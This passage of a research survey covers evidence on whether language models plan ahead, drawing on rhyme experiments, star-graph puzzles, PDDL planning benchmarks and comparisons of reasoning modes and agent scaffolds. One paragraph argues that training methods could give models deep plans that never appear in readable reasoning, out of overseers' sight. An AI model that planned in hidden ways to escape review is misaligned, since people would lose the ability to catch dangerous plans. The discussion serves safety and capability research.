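In 2025, Anthropic published causal evidence for both conditions in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They split Haiku's activations into features, each of which responds to roughly one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words "like a starving" disappeared along with "rabbit", so the planned word had shaped the middle of the line as well as its end. Across a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

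*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated, either because Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan or because the method missed some features. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them.

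Maar and colleagues therefore ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations for lines that end in one sound, subtracted the average for lines that end in another, and added the difference at a single position while the model processed a new first line. Google's Gemma2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed, except in two of the models that rhymed least reliably.

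They also tested whether the middle of the line makes a rhyming ending more likely. They removed the first line and the final word from couplets whose second lines the models had written, then had the model write a new ending. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". Nothing in that fragment suggests it comes from a poem. Across the fragments, every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the models had evidently written lines that a rhyming word would finish naturally.

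Maar and colleagues found a similar result with questions. When they steered a model from the answer "eye" towards "heart", for example, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This happened in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning, their term for planning in the activations, is universal and starts at 1 billion weights or below.

### Why two studies of rhyme disagree

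Ma and Rui reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, and found that only one, Gemma-3-27B, used the rhyme information at the line break. This table gives the share of couplets that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

| Model | Replacing the last word of the first line | Replacing the line break |
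|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The two studies' measurements hardly conflict. Maar and colleagues got most of their results by steering at the last word of the first line, where Ma and Rui also found strong effects in all but the smallest Qwen models. When Maar and colleagues steered at the line break instead, only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2.

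The dispute is over what an effect at the last word proves. The activations there represent the word "fright" itself, so replacing them with those for "fear" is much like editing the prompt. A model without a plan, which looked up the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, would respond in the same way. The line break has no sound of its own, so an effect there means that the model moved the rhyme there before starting the second line and read it from there later. Ma and Rui require this before they call a position a planning site.

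Their requirement is probably too strict as a test of planning in general. A model could write towards a rhyme while referring back to the original word each time, just as a person can plan a route while repeatedly checking the address. Maar and colleagues' fragment test is evidence for this, since it does not depend on where the model keeps the rhyme. Many models probably prepare for the rhyme to some extent, but very few seem to make a separate copy of it first.

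It is less clear how far ahead models prepare a rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, components that carry information between positions. These heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affected word choice only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models, which did little planning at the start of the second line. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

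Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets. Steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in their larger models, but the words written under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The steering stayed on during this comparison and may have promoted the new rhyme strongly enough to mask a small contribution from the words. With the steering off, the models returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time after the steered words and nearly always after the original ones. The second figure is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets that already rhymed. Still, the steered words seem to have had some effect, which would fit with planning over the last few words of a line.

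### A plan the model fails to use

The clearest case of an unused plan comes from a simpler task. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model must anticipate the noun to choose "an". The 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the others fell in between.

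In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into other features that promote "an". Deleting the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. This effect became much weaker when the researchers froze everything between those features and the output, which suggests that the "accountant" features were not just promoting "an" directly, without reasoning back from the noun. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is less plausible for a second task, in which there were 5 dogs, 4 left, and the model must write "is" before "1". Smaller models could work out the answer to this task but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

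Models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed on "an" although they had some of the same features. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activations of those features by five, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Multiplying random features did not help. This is very clear evidence that hidden planning ability exists, because the model represents the right word but its output doesn't reflect it, and amplifying the existing signal corrects the mistake without any training.

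The planning also extends only one word ahead. The researchers used the correct answer to choose which features to boost, and a user looking for a better plan would not have that answer. The mid-sized models also had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so in many of the failures they had little plan to use. The 14-billion-parameter model needed no boosting, so the hidden ability had already become ordinary behaviour one step up in size.

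Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models plan whole phrases. In only a small minority of couplets, Qwen3 models had features that promoted a particular word before it was due, such as "night" ahead of "in the night". The researchers used these features to steer models that were continuing 100 simple children's stories. The models often wrote the word, and the larger ones more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". A 2025 workshop version of the work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, already described this as planning that steering can elicit. But few continuations were coherent while also containing the word and preparing for it, and the results were sensitive to the strength of the steering.

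Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan late because planning is hard to learn and models can first improve in easier ways during pretraining. If a model in pretraining predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", it still makes its next prediction from the correct "an". In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes, so training may favor planning more strongly. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found that models with post-training generally scored higher on their planning measures than the same models without it, though they did not isolate which part of post-training was responsible.

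### How far ahead, and how many options

A writer planning a rhyme can choose the final word and accept any line that leads to it, whereas planning a journey or a project usually means comparing routes. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and studied how far ahead they plan and whether they consider alternatives. The researchers compressed the models' activations into short codes and calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about another.

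How far ahead the early activations carried information depended on the task. In an artificial language with mostly local grammatical rules, the activations before the first output token shared a lot of information with the model's state at that token, but about a fifth as much with its state ten tokens later. In a path-finding task, where the model had to write a route from a start to a goal, the shared information did not decline steadily. On short routes, the early activations shared more information with the second intermediate stop than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving a maze backwards from the exit.

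In the test of alternatives, each map contained two correct routes and a decoy, none of which shared intermediate stops. When the model solved a short map, its early activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it did not take as with the decoy. On longer maps, the ratio was only 1.45, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 60%. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had a ratio of 1.82 and an accuracy of 85% on the longer maps.

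This is closer to full planning than anything in the poems, since the model seems to represent which routes work before it chooses one. But the evidence is correlational. The model might represent the second route without comparing it with the first, and no one intervened on the model to check. The models were also small and trained specifically for the task, so the study is better evidence of what this kind of training can produce than of what happens inside a commercial chatbot.

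### Star graphs and the depth ceiling

Xu and colleagues measured depth more strictly, using the star graph puzzles on which GPT-5.4 planned five steps ahead, or seven with solved examples. A star graph has k branches of m points each. The model gets a shuffled list of the links and must name the first point on the branch that leads to the target. They left out branches of two points, where the model can look up the answer because it is linked directly to the target.

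Guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer branches, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, so an accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. A model counts as having latent planning capacity at depth m if its skill is clearly above zero for at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10), meaning that guessing would do as well at most once in 100,000 tests. This threshold is low. With ten branches, 26 correct answers out of 100 are enough, while guessing would give about 10. Without solved examples, GPT-5.4 passed at depth five with an average skill of only 0.46. The published depths are therefore the furthest at which a model shows any sign of planning, and reliable performance often ends at shallower depths.

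The researchers then trained models on the puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. No training example showed any intermediate point on the branch, and each model saw puzzles of a single depth, so it could not learn on easy puzzles and work up to hard ones. A tiny model with 1.6 million weights learned to solve depth three but failed at depth four, even with four times as many layers. Qwen 2.5-7B also reached only depth three. Qwen3-8B and Qwen 2.5-32B reached four, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many weights as the tiny model but got only two steps deeper. Size also helped with breadth, since the large models easily solved depth-three puzzles with ten branches and the tiny model could not.

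The tiny model learned in two stages. First it learned to name any point next to the centre, which is the same as guessing among the branches. Then its accuracy on new puzzles either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while it memorised the training examples. The larger models went through the same two stages. This is a real jump in a planning skill, and accuracy alone would have given no warning of it. However, most of the models needed thousands of training examples on one narrow puzzle to make the jump.

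Five or seven steps may not be a hard limit. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples per setting because of the cost, and they could not fine-tune GPT-5.4. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. But more data did not fix the open models' failures, and models went abruptly from near-perfect performance to guessing when the branch grew by one point. A model that needed only slightly more data would more likely have shown partial success.

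### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Models trained on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never beat chance, but some models trained on five-step puzzles beat chance on puzzles of up to eight steps, which they had never seen. These models could therefore carry out an eight-step strategy at least some of the time, although training on eight-step puzzles would not have led them to it. Xu and colleagues call finding a strategy during training "discovery" and carrying it out "execution".

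The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. When models failed on problems deeper than those they were trained on, they often named a point on the correct branch but too far along it. Such mistakes made up 95% of all errors for Qwen 2.5-7B. The attention patterns in the tiny model suggest why. Its early layers attended to the target, and its later layers attended to points progressively closer to the centre. A model that works backwards like this would stop partway along the right branch if it ran out of layers or lost track.

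Writing the plan down removes most of the difficulty. The Qwen models learned to write out twenty-step routes backwards in 20 training updates, or between 160 and 640 examples at the batch sizes in the paper. The tiny model also managed twenty steps, except when there were ten branches. However, these models did not discover the method themselves, because the prompt included an instruction to work backwards and every training example demonstrated it.

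A model can learn to do internally some of the planning it first learned to do in writing. Xu and colleagues started with a tiny model that wrote out the whole route, then removed the written points one at a time, beginning with the first, so that the model had to work them out internally. It eventually solved six-step puzzles without writing anything down, twice the depth it could learn from final answers alone. The method worked only on puzzles with two branches, and it failed at seven steps.

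The distinction also helps to explain two earlier results that seem to contradict each other. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models to write the entire route outwards from the centre, and the models failed completely. They attribute this to the model always seeing the correct route so far during training. Suppose the route is 7, 3, 12, 5, 9. Once the model has seen "7, 3", it can find 12 by following the link from 3, and it can continue this way to the end without considering the target. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Only the first choice, from 7 to 3, requires a plan. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the easy points absorb the training signal, leaving too little for the model to learn the first choice. At test time the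 model has to make that choice itself, and it picks a branch at random.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes how this failure led to a broader conjecture that predicting the next token may be fundamentally unsuited to learning to plan. The results of Xu and colleagues are evidence against the strong form of that conjecture. Their models also learned by predicting the next token, but they had to predict only the first point, so they had no way to cheat. Xu and colleagues also tried shallower puzzles than Bachmann and Nagarajan had, and the tiny model could solve only those.

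By contrast, Saparov and colleagues reported in 2025 that small models could search at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single forward pass. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to those models' training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. Each extra step repeats the same computation, so a model that has learned to go back three steps has most of what it needs for four. A model trained only on deep problems gets no credit until it can solve an entire problem.

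| Model and method | Steps solved |
|---|---|
| Tiny model, final answers only | 3 |
| Tiny model, written steps gradually removed | 6, with two branches |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, final answers only | 5 |
| Best models trained on shallower puzzles | up to 8 |
| GPT-5.4, no training, three solved examples | 7 |
| Small models trained on mixed depths (Saparov and colleagues) | at least 15 |
| Qwen models, steps written out | 20, the most anyone tried |

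So the architecture can plan much further ahead in one pass than GPT-5.4 does. Current models lack the right training. Pretraining apparently doesn't supply it, at least for this puzzle, even though ordinary text contains problems of every depth.

### How much is left to unlock

These results make it unlikely that today's models silently work out long plans and then fail to act on them, which is one version of the planning overhang hypothesis. If they did, GPT-5.4 should have managed more than seven steps on a task that only requires repeating one simple operation. Real problems contain hints and familiar patterns, so a model might get further on them without writing anything down. But those hints and patterns would reduce the number of steps it had to look ahead, so it still wouldn't be tracing a long plan.

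A sudden unlock is more likely for plans that a model writes out. Going from five steps to twenty is a large and abrupt gain from only a few hundred examples, which fits the hypothesis. Anyone who had judged these models by their immediate answers would have badly underestimated their ability to plan.

But reasoning models already get most of this gain, because they write out their steps by default. There may still be other strategies that models can execute but have not discovered. Working backwards from the target was one of these, and it was easy to teach because the researchers already knew it. Nobody has a short procedure to put in the prompt for managing a company or planning a research programme, and the steps in those tasks differ from one another. The star graph experiments show how an overhang could arise and close quickly, but they do not estimate how many undiscovered strategies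 remain. Tests that compare models with and without written reasoning on harder planning problems are more informative about that number.

Xu and colleagues argue that if models have to write down any deep plan, people can read the plan and catch a dangerous one. An overhang unlocked through writing would then at least be visible. But the ceiling on latent planning reflects how developers train models now. Mixed-depth training and the gradual removal of written steps both deepened latent planning in small models. A developer who applied them to a large model, perhaps only to save the cost of long chains of thought, might get deeper plans that nobody can read.

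## Planning tests with and without written reasoning

Most planning problems, unlike the star graph puzzles, involve choosing among different kinds of action, some of which block or undo others. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, have many such problems, and software can check every answer. In 2022 and 2023, many researchers concluded from these tests that language models could not plan, but the best models now match specialised planning programs on them.

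### A task that software can check

Blocksworld is the standard example. Blocks stand on a table or on each other, and a hand moves them one at a time. Suppose A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The current arrangement of blocks is called the state. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can perform it, and effects, which change the state. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

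A plan that works is to take C off A, put C on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. Starting by putting B on C is tempting because it achieves half the goal at once, but it leaves A underneath both blocks, so the tower has to be taken apart again. A program called a validator checks the plan by testing each action's preconditions in turn, applying its effects and comparing the final state with the goal. Any valid sequence passes, so the validator needs no reference answer, and a single illegal action fails the whole plan.

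Planning researchers write these problems in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which can also describe deliveries. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a vehicle can pick up a package only if both are in the same place and the vehicle has enough spare capacity. After the pickup, the package is in the vehicle and the spare capacity falls by the package's weight.

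### The finding that models could not plan

*PlanBench* (2022) tested language models on problems like these, written in ordinary English. GPT-4 and InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, failed most of the Blocksworld tests, and the researchers called language models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". The problems were not hard. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they had at most five blocks, most had a solution of eight steps or fewer, and people solved 78% in a preliminary trial. On the problems InstructGPT-3 did solve, its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the example plan in the prompt.

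Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic of Blocksworld but replaces the names of actions and properties with meaningless or misleading words. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 results in which GPT-4 solved 40% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 4% of the mystery version. A system that worked from the rules alone should have done about equally well on both, so many researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns.

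Chain-of-thought prompts and fine-tuning did not change this result. OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, did much better on puzzles than its predecessors, but the early reasoning models still performed worse than classical planning programs and cost far more to run.

### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test. It used 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, all newly generated so that models could not have seen the answers in training. PlanBench uses at most five blocks, but these Blocksworld tasks have up to 477, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. Each model got the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no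 tools, and a validator checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with all names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
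| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (common baseline planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (2023 competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu, the best planner, depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the Childsnack tasks, which involve making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without that domain, Gemini would have lost overall. It solved fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu in coordinating planetary rovers (16 against 31) and running a lift (36 against 45). Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats.

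The length of the plans also overstates how much looking ahead they required. Several ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid lift schedule of 1,729 steps. But in Blocksworld Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a method that always works and never requires a choice between alternatives. This is impressive execution, like the long running totals that reasoning models managed in the tests by Sinha and colleagues. Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid and cannot pull them back, is a better test of foresight because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

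### Recognition, effort and cost

Replacing the names in a planning problem with random ones does not reliably hide which problem it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (package delivery) and Floortile (robots painting a floor) in its written reasoning from their structure alone. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Gemini model treated a scattered list of facts about blocks as a set of towers, probably because it had already learned the puzzle.

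With random names, Gemini went from 141 solved tasks to 134 in the four domains it never identified, and from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen most in the domains it never identified. The differences are small enough to be partly noise, since each model had one attempt per task and Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write a planning program instead of a plan, some even did better with meaningless names, such as "(p2 o1 o3)" in place of "(at dog kitchen)".

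Gemini wrote much longer reasoning on the random-name tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens. Changing the names reduced the number of tasks solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26% for GPT-5, but by only 6% for Gemini, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 relied more on what the words mean.

Planning this way takes far more computing resources than using a classical planner, which runs on one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips just to run. A classical planner is therefore the better choice for anyone who already has the problem in PDDL. For the overhang hypothesis, however, the relevant comparison is with pretraining a new model or paying a person, and generating even 65,536 tokens costs little compared with either.

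### What the jump from 20 to 205 shows

GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-5 is a different model, OpenAI trained it to reason, and it writes long reasoning before it answers. Because all three things changed at once, the comparison cannot show that reasoning unlocked hidden planning ability. Corrêa and colleagues think the training probably caused the improvement.

The score of 20 probably also underestimates what GPT-4.1 could do, because the prompt told models to "provide only the plan". GPT-5 reasons before it answers anyway, but GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning stage, so if it followed the prompt, it wrote its plan without reasoning first. Nobody tested GPT-4.1 on the same 360 tasks with a prompt that invited it to reason first. It might have solved 25 of them or 150, which would have very different implications for the hypothesis.

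An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing only how it reasons. The model would answer the same tasks immediately, then with a prompt that asks for written reasoning, and then in its trained reasoning mode, if it has one. A large gain from the prompt alone, in a model with no reasoning training, would show that the model already had the ability and that a prompt was enough to elicit it. If the gain appeared only in the trained mode, it would be due to the training, which could have either released an existing ability or added a new one. The experimenters should also let the model make repeated short attempts that use as many tokens as one long one, to see whether reasoning helps beyond the extra computation it uses.

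Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to answer both with and without written reasoning, using the same weights. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that with thinking off, the software inserts an empty block of reasoning, and the model has learned in training to answer directly after it. Comparing the two modes therefore shows how much writing helps a model that has learned to use it, but not what the model could do before that training.

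### The same model with reasoning off and on

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 ran part of this experiment, but none had all three conditions. *BANGLAPLAN*, for example, compared Qwen3.5-27B with thinking mode off and on. The clearest example is *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), which showed models pictures of 100 mazes and asked for the exact shortest route, or a statement that none existed. *Sanzaru* (2026) used a cooperative game about a bomb, in which the players have different information and must work out how to communicate.

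| Task and model | Reasoning off | Limited reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, GPT-5.4 | 12% | 85% | 91% |
| Mazes, GPT-5.5 | 15% | 92% | 96% |
| Bomb game, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.4% | 30.6% | 59.7% |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes, where the route is a straight line, so it could read the mazes. Of 15 mazes with walls on a quarter of the squares, it solved one with reasoning off and 13 with reasoning set to low, which used about 1,450 tokens per maze instead of 90. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting made much less difference, adding between three and seven points.

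The models solved the mazes by converting each picture to a grid of text and then listing routes step by step. Rodríguez Salgado calls this brute force and contrasts it with the way a person sees a path. It still counts as planning for the purposes of the hypothesis, because the model chooses its moves by working out where they lead. But it needs more tokens as the mazes grow. On ten mazes of 20 by 20 squares, GPT-5.5 hit its token limit and solved only four.

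In the bomb game, an evaluator who only tested thinking capped at 4,096 tokens would have estimated the elicitation gap at 10 points, but tests with unlimited thinking showed it was at least 39. With the cap, teams ran out of time less often than with thinking off (41 games instead of 75) but took the wrong action more often (109 instead of 97). On the harder games, in which several actions had to stay correct while the bomb changed, success rose from 8.3% with thinking off to 50.0% with no cap.

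Whether written reasoning helps depends on the task. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking mode improved the planning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus in simulated physical tasks, but made them significantly worse at precise actions such as alignment and navigation. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on four puzzles that included Blocksworld. The models without thinking did as well or better on easy versions of the puzzles. Thinking helped on medium versions, but every model scored zero on the hard ones.

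Shojaee and colleagues also compared models with and without thinking when both could use the same total number of tokens. The models without thinking could make many attempts, and any correct attempt counted as a success. The models with thinking still did better on the medium puzzles, so their advantage there did not come only from extra computation. This is good evidence that working through a problem in order lets a model produce plans that it does not produce by repeated guessing.

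Written reasoning can also help more with some kinds of planning question than others. On the questions used by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% when answering directly and 62.0% with thinking on and worked examples of reasoning in the prompt. The improvement was mostly in judging single steps, as they had found across their models. To test whether the models' activations contained information missing from their answers, they trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a proposed answer was valid. On questions about an action's immediate effects, the probe was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases it was right while the model was wrong. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, its accuracy was only about 58%.

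So a better prompt could bring out more in the first case, but not much in the second. The probe was trained on labelled examples, which the model did not have, so 45% is a generous estimate of what the model could have used. Even so, the two kinds of question differ sharply, and Huang and colleagues conclude that elicitation alone is unlikely to fix the weakness in reachability.

### What prompts did for older models

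The best evidence about hidden ability comes from models that had no reasoning mode. Bohnet and colleagues took models from October 2024 and changed only the prompts. The model wrote a plan, with 16 solved problems in the prompt as examples. It then checked the plan one action at a time, looking up the preconditions, deciding whether they held and writing out the resulting state. If it found a mistake, it tried again with the failed plan and the criticism in its context, up to ten times. No validator or other outside program helped.

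| Test | Model | Plan only | With self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 89.3% |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | GPT-4o | 42.8% | 64.2% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3% | 37.8% |
| Logistics | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| Logistics, harder | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9% | 32.8% |

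The two best Gemini results on Blocksworld also used a vote among five checks of each plan. On a slightly harder Blocksworld set, the method took about six calls to the model per problem without the vote and about 14 with it. Even 14 calls is a small amount of compute by any standard in the hypothesis.

After earlier attempts at self-checking failed, researchers concluded that language models could not usefully criticise their own plans because they approved too many bad ones. Much of the difference seems to lie in the instructions. On that harder set, the full prompt, which included a step-by-step procedure and the rules of the domain, raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues only asked the model to verify the plan by chain of thought, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.5%, a gain small enough to suggest that self-checking does not work.

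This is a planning overhang. It was large on ordinary Blocksworld and easy to unlock, and Bohnet and colleagues published the method more than a year after the models' release. But it is limited evidence about the bigger jump to reasoning models, for two reasons. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld, so not every model had the ability to unlock. The gains also shrank as the problems got harder. On Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 37.3% even with a perfect outside check on each plan, so its main difficulty was producing a correct plan at all.

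Newer models don't have this difficulty. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Gemini 3 Flash on its own solved 97% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems in PlanBench. The two sets of problems are not identical, and PlanBench has been public long enough for models to have trained on it. But that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 38% and 97%, given how well Gemini 3.1 Pro did on new tasks with random names. Better prompts probably account for only a modest part of the rise from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on the 360 tasks, which are harder than anything Bohnet and colleagues tried.

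### How to read a failed planning test

The researchers who reported in 2022 and 2023 that language models could not plan were mostly right about the models they tested. GPT-3.5 still solves none of the 360 tasks, and no one has found a prompt that makes GPT-3 a good planner. But they wrongly generalized the result to all language models. The evidence that overturned this broader claim came mainly from new models, so the episode is weaker support for a hidden overhang than it first appears.

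Models often fail these tests for reasons other than poor planning, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 6% of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes when given pictures and 80% when given the same mazes as text, so its problem was mostly reading the pictures. In the 2024 paper *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Gemini 1.5 Pro's results improved when the prompt included "Your plan as plain text without formatting" instead of "My plan is as follows".

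The length of the answer can also be an obstacle. Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At two tokens per move, the full list would exceed the experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that when the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were highly accurate on 15 disks and used under 5,000 tokens.

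That reply is only partly convincing. The models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves, well inside the token limit. They failed at about the same point when the prompt gave them the algorithm and they only had to follow it. Also, a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise that a model may have memorized. The evidence suggests that the models could produce the solution method but could not reliably write out hundreds of moves, which is a real limitation in execution rather than an inability to plan.

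Undisclosed or unnoticed settings cause trouble as well. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 on its own averaged about 28% across four PlanBench tests, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's planning got that much worse. A likelier explanation is that GPT-5.4 ran with little or no written reasoning, the condition in which it solved only 12 of the 100 mazes. Their grading was also imprecise, because a language model judged the plans, and regrading the same GPT-5.4 answers moved the scores by 6 to 10 points. (Adding an external solver took GPT-5.4 to at least 90% on all four tests.)

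Claims about fundamental limits deserve the most suspicion. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found in *SokoBench* that reasoning models got steadily worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles that needed more than 25 moves, and suggested a fundamental constraint on how far ahead such models can plan. La Malfa and colleagues then tested models on the hardest of these puzzles, with corridors 90 to 100 squares long. GPT-5 solved 34% of them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model that was already available, solved 78%, so the limit applied to some reasoning models but not all.

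A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when it persists across changes of prompt, format and reasoning budget. The reachability questions in the tests by Huang and colleagues come closest to showing such a failure. Models with reasoning on were right 2.8% of the time when asked to name an action that could never become possible, and neither larger models nor note-taking files made much difference. Yet the same models chose the right answer 69% of the time when given four options, where guessing would give 25%, so even here they can recognise an answer that they almost never find themselves.

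## Same model, different surrounding software

A scaffold can change a model's behaviour much more than a single prompt can. By 2026, several researchers had run experiments that kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold. The differences ranged from zero to more than 80 percentage points, but the largest ones have less to do with planning than they seem to.

### Three common scaffolds

Suppose an agent gets a spreadsheet of museums and has to say which of the Spanish ones had the most visitors last year. The visitor figures are only on the web.

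The simplest scaffold is an act-and-observe loop, usually called ReAct. The model picks one action, such as opening the spreadsheet. The scaffold runs it, adds the result to the model's context and prompts the model for the next action, until the model submits an answer. The model can change course after every result, but nothing makes it plan beyond the next action.

A plan-then-execute scaffold has two phases. In the first, the model writes a plan without access to tools, such as listing the Spanish museums, looking up their visitor figures and comparing them. In the second, the same model gets the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. This makes the model think ahead, but it has to plan before seeing any data. If the museum spreadsheet lists cities instead of countries, the plan will lack a step for working out which cities are in Spain.

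A planner-actor-rater scaffold has three roles, normally filled by the same model with different instructions. The planner breaks the task into pieces, the actor uses tools to do one piece, and the rater checks the result and either sends it back for revision or marks the task finished. For example, in a task that uses figures from several museums, a good rater might flag one that is from the wrong year.

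In all three scaffolds, a person designed the routine, but the model makes the decisions about the task. If a model does better in the second or third scaffold with the same tools, that is fairly good evidence that it could plan better than it did in the loop.

### The GAIA comparison

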